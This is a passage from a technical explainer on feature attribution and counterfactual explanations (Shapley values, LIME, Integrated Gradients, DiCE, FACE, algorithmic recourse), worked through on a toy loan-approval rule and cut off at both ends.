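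Lundberg and Lee replace some of these axioms with a condition they call consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before, that feature's share must not fall. The shares are again unique for a given v, but the axioms don't determine v, which specifies the model's output when some features are missing.

### Compared with whom?

Suppose the bank compares the applicant with one ideal customer, with all three advantages (1,1,1), instead of all eight. The unknown features now take the value 1. The bank approves the ideal customer and refuses the applicant, so the shares must sum to −1. Her income gets 0 because the ideal customer has one too. The record and the guarantor get −1/2 each, because the decision changes only when both are missing. The rule and the applicant are the same as before, but the missing guarantor no longer counts for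 more than the missing record.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* connects the two calculations. This 2021 paper proves that filling in the missing features from a set of references gives the average of the shares for each reference alone. For the loan rule, those shares are:

| Reference applicant | Income | Record | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
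| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (0,1,0) | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | +1/6 | −1/3 | −5/6 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1,1,0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (1,1,1) | 0 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Average | +1/12 | −7/24 | −5/12 |

The positive share for income comes entirely from the two references with a clean record and no income. If a bank used only its existing borrowers as references, and all of them had steady incomes, income's share would be zero. With the all-zeros reference (0,0,0), which many programs use by default, every share is zero, so the applicant learns nothing about why she was refused.

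So an attribution explains why the model gave one output rather than another, and the reference determines the output used for comparison. An applicant who wants to know why she did worse than people who got loans needs approved applicants as references. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that uses counterfactual explanations as references. A developer who wants to know why the model's score is unusual may prefer a sample of the training data. I expect few applicants would guess which comparison a chart of shares uses, so a lender should state it.

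### Filling in correlated features

When the reference is a distribution, an attribution method must also specify how to fill in the unknown features. The interventional method ignores the known features when drawing values for the unknown ones, while the conditional method draws only from cases that match the known features. If the features are independent, both methods give the same result.

Take the earlier case in which nobody will act as guarantor for a person without a clean record. Two of the eight applicants, (0,0,1) and (1,0,1), then never occur. If the other six are equally likely, the average output is 0.5, and the refused applicant's shares are:

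| Feature | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| No clean record | −0.39 | −0.49 |
| No guarantor | −0.22 | −0.11 |

Under the conditional method, knowing that she has no clean record implies that she has no guarantor either. The estimate therefore drops to 0 immediately, and the method attributes most of the drop to her record. The interventional method ignores this connection. Two of the six reference applicants have a guarantor, so it combines their guarantors with her poor record and runs the rule on applicants who cannot exist.

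The conditional method also has a drawback, because it can give a share to a feature that the model never uses. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example with two correlated features, in which the model returns the first and ignores the second. Suppose each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two agree in 90% of cases. When both are 1, the interventional shares are 0.5 and 0, while the conditional shares are 0.3 and 0.2, so the second feature gets 40% of the total.

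Researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) contrasts Merrick and Taly, who find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the model, with Adler and colleagues, who want to detect a feature's indirect influence. A regulator might side with Adler's group, since a lender can leave sex out of its model and still use features that reveal it. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) cites an argument that only the conditional approach is consistent with the axioms of probability. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes from two real applications that neither the conditional nor the interventional method is right in general. I find this persuasive. Interventional shares suit an engineer who wants to know what the model does with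 its inputs, while conditional shares suit a scientist who wants to know what the inputs reveal about the outcome.

Conditional shares are much harder to compute, because the conditional distributions are unknown and each coalition has its own. With 20 features, there are about a million distributions to estimate from the same data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models that are trained in advance on many tables and can then make predictions for a new table from examples. This avoids training a separate model for every coalition, but the estimates still depend on having enough cases that resemble the instance.

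Papers in this area use terms inconsistently. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "random" for draws that ignore the known features and reserves "interventional" for draws that follow the causal structure. If a higher income causes people to save more, fixing the income in an interventional draw changes the savings that the method fills in. The two kinds of draw are the same when no feature in the model causes another.

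### LIME

LIME gets its numbers by a different route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text and images as follows:

1. Divide the instance into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Create many variants by switching off a random selection of parts, for example by deleting words or greying out patches.
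3. Run the classifier on each variant.
4. Give each variant the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the instance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Select a limited number of parts and fit a linear model to the weighted results. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The loan rule has only eight possible inputs, so we can use all of them instead of a sample. With equal weights, the best linear fit is

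0.25 × income + 0.25 × record + 0.75 × guarantor.

This is a fair summary of the rule as a whole, but it predicts 0.25 for the refused applicant, whose true output is 0. The summary would also be the same for every other applicant, because equal weights don't depend on which applicant is being explained.

If the weight instead falls by a factor of nine for each feature that differs from hers, the coefficients become 0.09, 0.81 and 0.91. As the weights concentrate further on inputs close to hers, the coefficients approach 0, 1 and 1. These values exactly describe the inputs that differ from hers in one feature: gaining a record or a guarantor secures the loan, and losing the income changes nothing. The importance of her record therefore ranges from 0.25 to almost 1 depending on σ, and the data do not determine a correct value for σ.

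These coefficients are slopes, so they differ in meaning from Shapley values. Having a guarantor helps, so its coefficient is positive, but the applicant lacks one, so its Shapley share is negative. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's share is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Applying this to the equal-weight fit gives shares of +0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. They sum to −0.375 instead of −0.625 because the fit overestimates the model's output for the applicant by 0.25.

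LIME can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that one prediction depended on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

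The choice of parts limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no selection of patches can explain why. The linear model can also fit poorly if the classifier is far from linear even near the instance. Comparing the two models' outputs on the same variants shows how poor the fit is.

### Avoiding the sum over all coalitions

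The exact Shapley formula requires a value for each of the 2^d coalitions of d features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Beyond that, people usually sample or exploit the model's structure.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, samples. It fits the same kind of linear model as LIME, with one on-or-off variable per feature, but weights a coalition of k features by

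(d − 1) / [ C(d,k) × k × (d − k) ],

where C(d,k) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every coalition included, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. For 10 features, a coalition with one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition with five. A nearly empty coalition isolates what one feature contributes alone, and a nearly full one isolates what it adds to all the others. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so the fit has to match both perfectly, which guarantees completeness.

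In practice, KernelSHAP fits its linear model to a sample of coalitions, perhaps a few thousand out of a billion. It works for any model because it needs only the model's outputs. But the standard version assumes that features are independent, so it estimates interventional shares.

TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid sampling coalitions. Only the features that a tree tests on the way to a leaf can affect whether an input reaches that leaf. The algorithm can therefore go through each tree once and track how much weight goes down each branch for coalitions of each size, without listing the coalitions. Its running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 1,000 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, that product is about 2.3 million, however many features the data have.

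TreeSHAP computes exact shares for a particular v, which depends on how it handles missing features. It can fill them in from a reference dataset, or it can follow both branches of a split on a missing feature, weighting each by the number of training cases that went down it, which approximates the conditional method. Sarpong and Commey note that the two settings give different shares whenever features are correlated, so two analysts can correctly run TreeSHAP on the same forest and get different answers.

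### Integrated Gradients

For neural networks, the gradient provides information about each feature with less computation. It is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly, and training software already computes it. On its own, it can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x appears to have no importance, although it is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

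Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input r to the instance x:

φi = (xi − ri) × ∫ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

At each small step along the line, a feature's contribution to the change in output is its gradient multiplied by the change in the feature's value. A feature's share is the sum of its contributions over all the steps, and the shares of all the features add up to the whole change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per instance, even for images with thousands of pixels.

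The table for the loan rule has no gradients, because every input is either 0 or 1. A neural network trained on it would also produce outputs for fractional inputs. Suppose the network computes x3 + x1x2(1 − x3), which matches all eight rows. With the reference (1,1,1), the shares are 0, −1/2 and −1/2, the same as the Shapley values. With the reference (0,1,1), they are +1/6, −1/3 and −5/6, again the same as the Shapley values. A different network, which computes x1x2 + x3 and caps the result at 1, also matches all eight rows, but with the reference (0,1,1) its shares are +1/2, −1/2 and −1. The two networks give the same output for every real applicant, but their shares differ because they give different outputs for fractional inputs on the path between the reference and the applicant.

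Integrated Gradients can disagree with Shapley values even when the features are continuous. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a reference of (0,0) and an instance of (1,3). The first number is always the smaller along the straight line from the reference to the instance, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire output of 1. Shapley values give each number 1/2, because whichever one changes second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer.

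They did argue that the straight line is the natural path, since it is the only one that always treats symmetric features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a given class of methods. These axioms repair the uniqueness claims but don't help anyone choose a reference. A common reference for images is a completely black picture, which makes the factor (xi − ri) zero for every black pixel. If a network recognizes a panda by its black patches, those patches get no share.

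### Unstable, misread and manipulated numbers

Methods that use random sampling give slightly different results each time. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives distant variants little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees and warns against overlooking several sources of uncertainty in LIME's results. For the loan rule, if LIME fitted its equal-weight line to 100 random rows instead of the full table, each coefficient would typically be off by about 0.05. Income and record have the same true coefficient, so chance would decide which had the larger estimate. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take 2,500 rows, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows. Shapley values estimated from random orders follow the same rule as the number of orders grows.

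More sampling doesn't remove disagreements between attribution methods, because the methods estimate different quantities. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between the methods' explanations of the same prediction.

Correlated features cause a subtler misreading. Suppose one sensor records a patient's temperature plus some electrical noise, and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. The second reading has no statistical association with the temperature, but it gets a substantial share because the model uses it to remove the noise. *Explainable AI needs formalization* calls such features suppressor variables and lists SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients among the methods that give them weight. The share correctly describes the model, but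 it misleads a doctor who takes it as a sign that the second reading is itself a symptom.

One remedy is to give a single share to a group of correlated features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that separate shares cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but group shares can. This approach requires choosing the groups or learning them from data.

Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's owner can deliberately fool both LIME and SHAP by exploiting the artificial inputs these methods rely on. The owner adds a component that distinguishes real applications from the variants that an explanation method creates. The model then discriminates on real applications but applies a harmless rule to the variants. Since the explanation draws mostly on the variants, it mostly describes the harmless rule. A regulator who receives only a chart of shares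 cannot detect this. Conditional filling should make the trick harder because its inputs look more like real ones, but it requires a good model of what real applications look like.

### What a share cannot reveal about small changes

People often read a positive share as a sign that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a share of zero as a sign that the feature makes no difference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which the journal PNAS published in 2024, prove that neither inference is safe in general. Their main theorem applies under these conditions:

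- The method is complete, and it is also linear in the following sense: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients qualify.
- The feature can vary continuously around the instance. The proof would also work for a discrete feature with more than a few values.
- The reference includes some values of the feature outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
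- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the instance with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

A user who sees only the attribution has to guess how the output depends on the feature near the instance, such as whether it rises or falls. By the theorem, for any two such possibilities, no rule for guessing between them from the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss. More exactly, when a rule is used to detect one of the two, its guaranteed rate of correct detections cannot exceed its worst-case rate of false ones.

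The proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, the applicant's score is 0.4 and the average score over the reference is 0.6. Completeness requires income's share to be the difference, −0.2. Two models could both give her a score of 0.4, yet slightly more income would raise her score under one and lower it under the other. Each model could be adjusted at distant incomes until its average is 0.6, so income's share would be −0.2 in both. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such a pair exists for every possible value of the share.

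This is a worst-case result, and typical models might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a family of simple curves, ax^n − x, where a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. For a suitable reference, the sign of the share at x = 1 disagrees with the direction of the curve in 25% to 50% of cases.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. One test checked whether an attribution could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, for changes within 10% of the feature's range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

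I think the experiment is somewhat unfair to SHAP because it treats a higher share as a reason to raise the feature. Even in a linear model where income always helps, an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative share, because her income has lowered her score relative to the average. The experiment doesn't account for this, as a careful reader would. The same effect may explain why Integrated Gradients did better when the reference was each feature's minimum rather than its average, since no value can be below the minimum. The objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every possible way of interpreting the shares.

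Under the theorem, shares still correctly account for the difference in output between the instance and the reference. Gradients reliably describe sufficiently small changes, and a linear model's slopes can be recovered from its shares. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients don't have to be complete. It also doesn't cover the loan rule, because each feature has only two values, but the rule illustrates a similar problem. The applicant's income has a share of +1/12, yet losing it would not change her refusal.

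Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. Suppose one wants to know whether changing some features by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. For a single feature, their formula implies that five random trials would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that vary together, the same reliability takes roughly 20,000 trials, because the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

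## Finding an alternative input that changes the decision

The refused applicant can't reliably predict from an attribution what would happen if she changed something, but a program can find out by running the model on altered applications until one is approved. Usually a great many altered applications would succeed, so the program also needs a way to choose among them.

### The Wachter objective

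Wachter and colleagues treat the search as an optimization problem. Let x be the instance, x′ a candidate alternative, f the model's output and y′ the output that the person wants. The program looks for the x′ that minimizes

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is the squared gap between the model's output for the candidate x′ and the wanted output y′, multiplied by a weight λ. The second is the distance between x′ and the instance. A larger λ favors a smaller gap over a shorter distance. The program finds the best x′ for a small λ, then increases λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′.

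Software that trains neural networks by adjusting their internal weights can also search for an alternative input, by keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the input instead. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm that repeatedly takes small steps to reduce the total.

Suppose the bank uses the earlier network, which computes x3 + x1x2(1 − x3), and approves anyone whose output is above 0.5. The target output is 1, the distance is the sum of the changes to the three features, and each feature must stay between 0 and 1. If only the applicant's record, x2, changes, the objective is λ(x2 − 1)² + x2. For any λ up to 0.5, the best candidate leaves her record unchanged. The best value of x2 is 0.5 at λ = 1, 0.75 at λ = 2 and 0.99 at λ = 50, and the last two values secure the loan.

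The guarantor gives the same figures, so a search that starts at the instance raises the record and the guarantor equally at every step. At λ = 4 it stops with both at 0.5 and a total of 1.25, although raising the record alone to 0.875 would reduce the total to 0.94. Wachter and colleagues therefore start several searches from random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as further alternatives.

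A value of one half is meaningless for a clean record, and the same problem occurs with real data. In one experiment, a network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, coded as 0 or 1. The search proposed values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race. The remedy was to run the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, then keep the closer alternative.

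*Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the model's score is linear near the instance, this search can produce the same altered input as two standard methods for attacking models. With suitable settings, all three move straight towards the decision boundary. The paper's version of the objective multiplies the distance by λ instead of the gap, but the paper describes increasing λ until the search succeeds. That can't be right, because a larger λ would then pull the candidate back towards the instance.

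### Sampling outwards

Following a gradient doesn't work for a random forest, whose output is flat except where it jumps. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, describe a method called Growing Spheres that needs no gradient, no access to the model's internals and no data apart from the instance:

1. Draw random points in a small ball around the instance. If any of them gets a different decision, halve the radius and repeat until none does.
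2. Draw points in a thin layer just outside the ball, then in the next layer, and so on until some point gets a different decision. Keep the closest such point.
3. Reset that point's features to the instance's values one at a time, starting with the smallest change. Stop when the original decision returns.

The third step is necessary because a random point in a layer differs from the instance in nearly every feature. Laugel and colleagues tried the method on a random forest that used 58 features to predict whether an online article would get more than 1,400 shares. For one article that the forest predicted would fall short, the final alternative changed only two features: the popularity of the article's keywords and the popularity of the articles it referred to.

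The resetting step can still leave unnecessary changes, because it stops at the first feature it can't reset and never tests the features with larger changes. The random points may also describe impossible cases. Laugel and colleagues accept this because they want to learn about the classifier, even if the points are absurd.

### Several alternatives at once

A single alternative may be useless to the person who receives it, for example if it depends on something she can't change. Wachter and colleagues already suggested offering several different ones. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built this into the objective. Their method, DiCE, searches for a whole set of alternatives together and minimizes

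average loss + λ1 × average distance from the instance − λ2 × diversity.

Wachter's loss, the squared gap between the output and 1, keeps pushing the output towards 1 even after the decision has changed, which leads to needlessly large changes to the input. DiCE's loss falls to zero once the probability of the wanted class reaches about 0.73. DiCE measures diversity as the determinant of a matrix with one row and one column per alternative, in which each entry is 1 / (1 + the distance between two alternatives). For two alternatives at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is zero if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

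Mothilal and colleagues set λ1 to 0.5 and λ2 to 1. For yes-or-no features, their distance is the share of features that differ. The refused applicant has two obvious alternatives, (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), which differ from each other in two features out of three. Their diversity is 0.64 and their average distance from her is 1/3, for a total of −0.47. Replacing (1,0,1) with (0,0,1), an applicant who has a guarantor but no steady income, raises the diversity to 0.75 and the average distance to 1/2, for a total of −0.50. Lower is better, so the second pair is chosen over the first, even though one of its alternatives would have her find a guarantor and give up her income. She can prevent this by holding her income fixed, since DiCE lets users specify in advance which features may change and within what range.

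On four datasets about incomes, loans and bail, nearly all of DiCE's alternatives were valid, even with ten per instance. Searches without the diversity term returned more duplicates and failures as more alternatives were requested. However, the diversity term generally made DiCE's alternatives further from the instance. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) extends DiCE with expert knowledge.

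Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether the alternatives convey where the decision boundary lies. They simulated a human reader with a rule that gives each new case the class of the most similar example. Given the original input and at most ten alternatives, this rule predicted the model's decisions on nearby inputs about as accurately as LIME did with 5,000 samples. This is encouraging, but people may not generalize from examples this way.

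### Staying near real cases

An alternative input can be close to the original and still be implausible. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, imagine a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms without adding floor space might raise the valuation above that figure. The altered house would resemble houses in general, but not the houses that the model values above £500,000.

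Their method adds a term for the distance from a prototype, a typical case of the wanted class. A neural network called an encoder compresses each training case into a short list of numbers, and the program averages the lists of the nearest cases in that class to make the prototype. Without an encoder, the method uses a nearby real case instead. In one example, a search without a prototype turned a handwritten 5 into an image that the model classified as a 3 but that still looked like a 5. With a prototype, the search changed more pixels and produced a recognizable 6.

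The prototype also saves time when the program has access only to the model's outputs. Estimating a gradient for a 784-pixel image takes two runs of the model per pixel, or 1,568 runs per step. With a prototype, the program can drop the term that needs this gradient and run the model once per step to check the class.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that a person also needs a feasible route to the alternative. A low-skilled mortgage applicant might be told to double his salary, but he may have to improve his skills first. FACE links any two training cases that are within a set distance of each other. Each link's weight is its length multiplied by −log p, where p is the estimated density of the data at the link's midpoint. A link with p = 0.05 therefore has more than four times the weight of an equally long one with p = 0.5. A shortest-path algorithm then finds the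 route with the lowest total weight to a case that lies in a dense region and that the model assigns to the wanted class with enough confidence.

Users can rule out changes by removing links. The lender can remove links that would require someone to change sex or get younger, and an applicant can remove those that would require getting divorced. Poyiadzi and colleagues tested FACE only on an artificial dataset and two images of the digit 0, so their experiments don't show whether its routes would help loan applicants.

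Later papers improve the methods for finding a route to an alternative input. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses only a sample of the training data because a common implementation of FACE stores an entry for every pair of cases, or 100 million entries for 10,000 cases. *Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) builds a route step by step towards a known alternative and samples the density along each link, because the midpoint can lie in a dense region even when the rest of the link does not. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) uses a probabilistic model to estimate how likely each part of the route is.

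A more basic doubt is whether any of the people in the data has ever moved from one stage of a dense route to the next. Such a route has people at every stage, but they are usually different people, each recorded once.

### From one point to a guaranteed region

All these searches can miss an alternative that exists. A solver, by contrast, can prove that no permitted change would alter the decision. Mothilal and colleagues credit Russell with an efficient way to find diverse alternatives for linear models by integer programming. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe a similar tool by Ustun and colleagues, which also measures how hard it is for people in a given population to get a better decision.

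Even an exact search may return only a single alternative input. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with input (1,1,0), that statement covers only one row of the table. She can't tell from it whether the loan depends on keeping her income, which matters if clearing her record takes two years and she might lose her job in the meantime.

Ignatiev and colleagues therefore define a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which has three parts. The changed features are those that must take new values. The witness is one alternative input in which only those features differ from the instance. The supporting features must keep their present values for the new decision to be certain. All remaining features are free, and the guarantee holds whatever values they take. For the refused applicant there are two such explanations:

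| | Obtain a clean record | Add a guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Changed feature | clean record, from 0 to 1 | guarantor, from 0 to 1 |
| Witness | (1,1,0) | (1,0,1) |
| Supporting features | steady income | none |
| Free features | guarantor | steady income, clean record |

A guarantor would secure the loan whether or not the applicant keeps her income, but a clean record would secure it only if she does. These two alternative inputs are equally close to her own, so a method that returned only the inputs themselves would give her no reason to prefer the guarantor.

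The algorithm uses a solver to find such an explanation. It starts with every feature free to change, then fixes them one at a time at the instance's values. If fixing a feature would make a different decision impossible, it leaves that feature free. If it takes the applicant's features in the order income, record, guarantor, for example, it can fix her income and her missing record, because the bank could still approve her with a guarantor. It must then leave the guarantor free, because fixing that too would rule out approval. The features left free form a contrastive explanation, which is a set of features that can alter the decision when they change and all others stay the same, with no superfluous features in the set.

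The second pass starts from the witness. It keeps the changed features at their new values and tries to free each of the other features, as in the search for an abductive explanation. The features it can't free are the supporting features.

When features are continuous, the guarantee is narrow because the definition fixes the changed and supporting features at exact values. A proof that an income of £45,000 secures a loan doesn't necessarily cover an income of £46,000. This limit matters less for tree models than for neural networks, because a tree model's output stays the same between two neighbouring thresholds.

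### How the methods compare

Ignatiev and colleagues tested the method on the 21 datasets and 3,755 predictions they had used for abductive explanations, again with boosted trees and small ReLU networks. They used DiCE, Growing Spheres and an implementation of the Wachter objective to generate one alternative each, and checked every result by running the model on it. For the conjunctive method, the table counts changed features but not supporting ones.

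| Model | Method | Successes out of 3,755 | Features changed, mean (median) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | Conjunctive | 3,755 | 2.0 (1) | 2.1 s |
| Boosted trees | DiCE | 3,754 | 2.3 (2) | 0.5 s |
| Boosted trees | Growing Spheres | 3,755 | 3.5 (3) | 5.5 s |
| Boosted trees | Wachter objective | 3,461 | 20.6 (16) | 41.1 s |
| ReLU networks | Conjunctive | 3,755 | 2.1 (1) | 0.3 s |
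| ReLU networks | DiCE | 3,755 | 2.1 (2) | 0.4 s |
| ReLU networks | Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.8 (9) | 27.6 s |
| ReLU networks | Wachter objective | 3,357 | 20.1 (15) | 4.2 s |

The conjunctive method changed no more features than DiCE in 87% of cases for the trees and 80% for the networks, and no more than the other two methods in at least 95% of cases. So its guarantee seldom requires the person to change an extra feature.

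The set of changed features is subset-minimal but not always the smallest possible, so another method can change fewer. On one dataset of DNA sequences, this method changed 6.1 features on average for the network, while DiCE changed 4.2.

The comparison is also less informative about DiCE and the Wachter objective than it appears from the table. Ignatiev and colleagues ran DiCE in a random-sampling mode and requested only one alternative at a time, so its diversity term had no effect. The implementation of the Wachter objective minimizes the total size of the changes rather than their number, and its target was a probability of 1, which requires larger changes than crossing the decision boundary. Ignatiev and colleagues warn against reading the results as a general ranking.

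A separate check looked for unnecessary changes by computing an abductive explanation of the new decision for each successful alternative. If the explanation omits a changed feature, the person could have left that feature alone. This happened for 23% of DiCE's alternatives on the trees and 9% on the networks, compared with 99% and 83% for the Wachter objective.

The share of features that the guarantee leaves free depends on the model. For the trees, an average of 58% of all features were free, or 49% counting only the features that the model uses. For the networks, only 17% were free, and in 22% of cases the guarantee covered only the witness itself. One reason is that the solver often returns a witness very close to the decision boundary, where small disturbances can reverse the decision. Moving the witness further across the boundary, without changing any more features, raised the free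 share to 22% and cut the cases with no free features to 12%. Even so, the average explanation for a network had about 19 supporting features, and few people could keep 19 circumstances constant while trying to change two others.

Ignatiev and colleagues also tried listing every alternative that changes the fewest features. For the loan applicant, the list has two entries, a clean record and a guarantor. For the boosted trees, the program hit the five-minute limit on 428 of the 3,755 predictions. Where it finished, the number of these alternatives ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19.

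### From an altered input to recourse

An altered input that changes a model's decision often doesn't offer recourse, which is action a person can take to obtain a different decision. In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, a model predicts that a 22-year-old woman with a high-school education earns no more than $50,000. One alternative that would reverse the prediction is a 65-year-old married man with a master's degree. This alternative is useful to someone checking the model for bias, but the woman can't act on it.

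Marking some features as unchangeable rules out the most obviously unrealistic alternatives. Other features, such as age, can change in only one direction, and some changes require others, since a person can't obtain a degree without getting older. Mothilal and colleagues therefore filter out alternatives that break known causal constraints.

Causal effects between features can also make an alternative misleading, even when every change in it is possible. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of a bank that adds an applicant's salary to five times her account balance and lends if the total reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000. If the bank looks for the smallest change to her salary alone, it will tell her to earn $100,000. But if 30% of any raise goes into her account, a salary of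 $85,000 would bring her balance to $28,000, which is exactly enough, so the counterfactual explanation overstates the raise she needs by $15,000.

Causal effects can also work against her. If a lender's model favours long employment, a better-paid job raises her income but resets her years with the employer. Karimi and colleagues recommend searching for the action that requires the least effort instead of the closest input, and using a causal model to predict how that action changes the other features. However, somebody has to supply the causal model. In a second paper from 2020, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true causal equations, and proposed actions that succeed with high probability instead.

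Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models. They argue that an accurate causal model is hard to build and hard to explain to the public, and that one purpose of a counterfactual explanation is to help people find errors in their records. I think this is a good defence when the aim is to find errors. If the bank has recorded the applicant's salary wrongly, correcting the entry won't change her balance, so $100,000 is the right figure. The defence is poor if she intends to use the explanation as advice.

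The bank may also retrain its model before she has finished making the change. Suppose that while she works towards a salary of $85,000, the weight on her balance falls from 5 to 4.8. Her new score would be 219,400, and the bank would refuse her again. A salary of about $87,300 would have been enough under both versions. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, automate this precaution by searching for an alternative that still succeeds under the worst change to the model within a chosen limit. A wider limit gives more protection but usually means the person has to change more. The guarantee of a conjunctive counterfactual doesn't cover retraining, because it was proved only for the old model.

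A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it might hesitate because an applicant who meets the model's conditions won't necessarily repay the loan. Poyiadzi and colleagues warn that if an applicant's changes put her near the decision boundary in a region with few data points, where the model is less reliable, she may get her loan and then default.

### The hidden assumptions

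Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020) make a broader criticism in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. They argue that the usefulness of counterfactual explanations, and of the statements of principal reasons that US credit law requires from lenders, depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook. Both select a few features to show the applicant and leave out the rest. Most of the examples and remedies in the table have already appeared in this section or follow from the methods above.

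| Assumption | How it can fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A changed feature corresponds to an action | A new job changes income and years of employment together | A causal model |
| The training data show how hard each change is | Incomes vary widely, so a large raise counts as a small change | Asking the person what each change would cost her |
| The change matters only to this decision | A second job leaves no time to care for a relative | Letting the person rule out changes |
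| The model stays the same | The bank retrains it | A safety margin, or a promise to honour the advice |
| Going further never hurts | The bank approves an income of £45,000 but refuses £50,000 | A model with monotonic constraints |
| The outcome is a yes or a no | The bank approves the loan at a very high interest rate | A target for the terms as well as the approval |

These remedies answer much of the criticism, and Barocas and colleagues acknowledge that research can work around some of the problems. For example, the 2022 work on preference elicitation estimates how hard different changes would be for a person by asking her to choose between possible courses of action. But most of the remedies require information that the lender doesn't have. To give an applicant advice that suits her life, the lender has to learn about her family, health and plans, although counterfactual explanations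 were appealing partly because they let her decide for herself what to change. Barocas and colleagues regard this as a paradox about autonomy. They also see a conflict between giving applicants enough detail to be useful and keeping the model secret, since each additional alternative reveals another input that the model would approve.

### Who chooses the alternative

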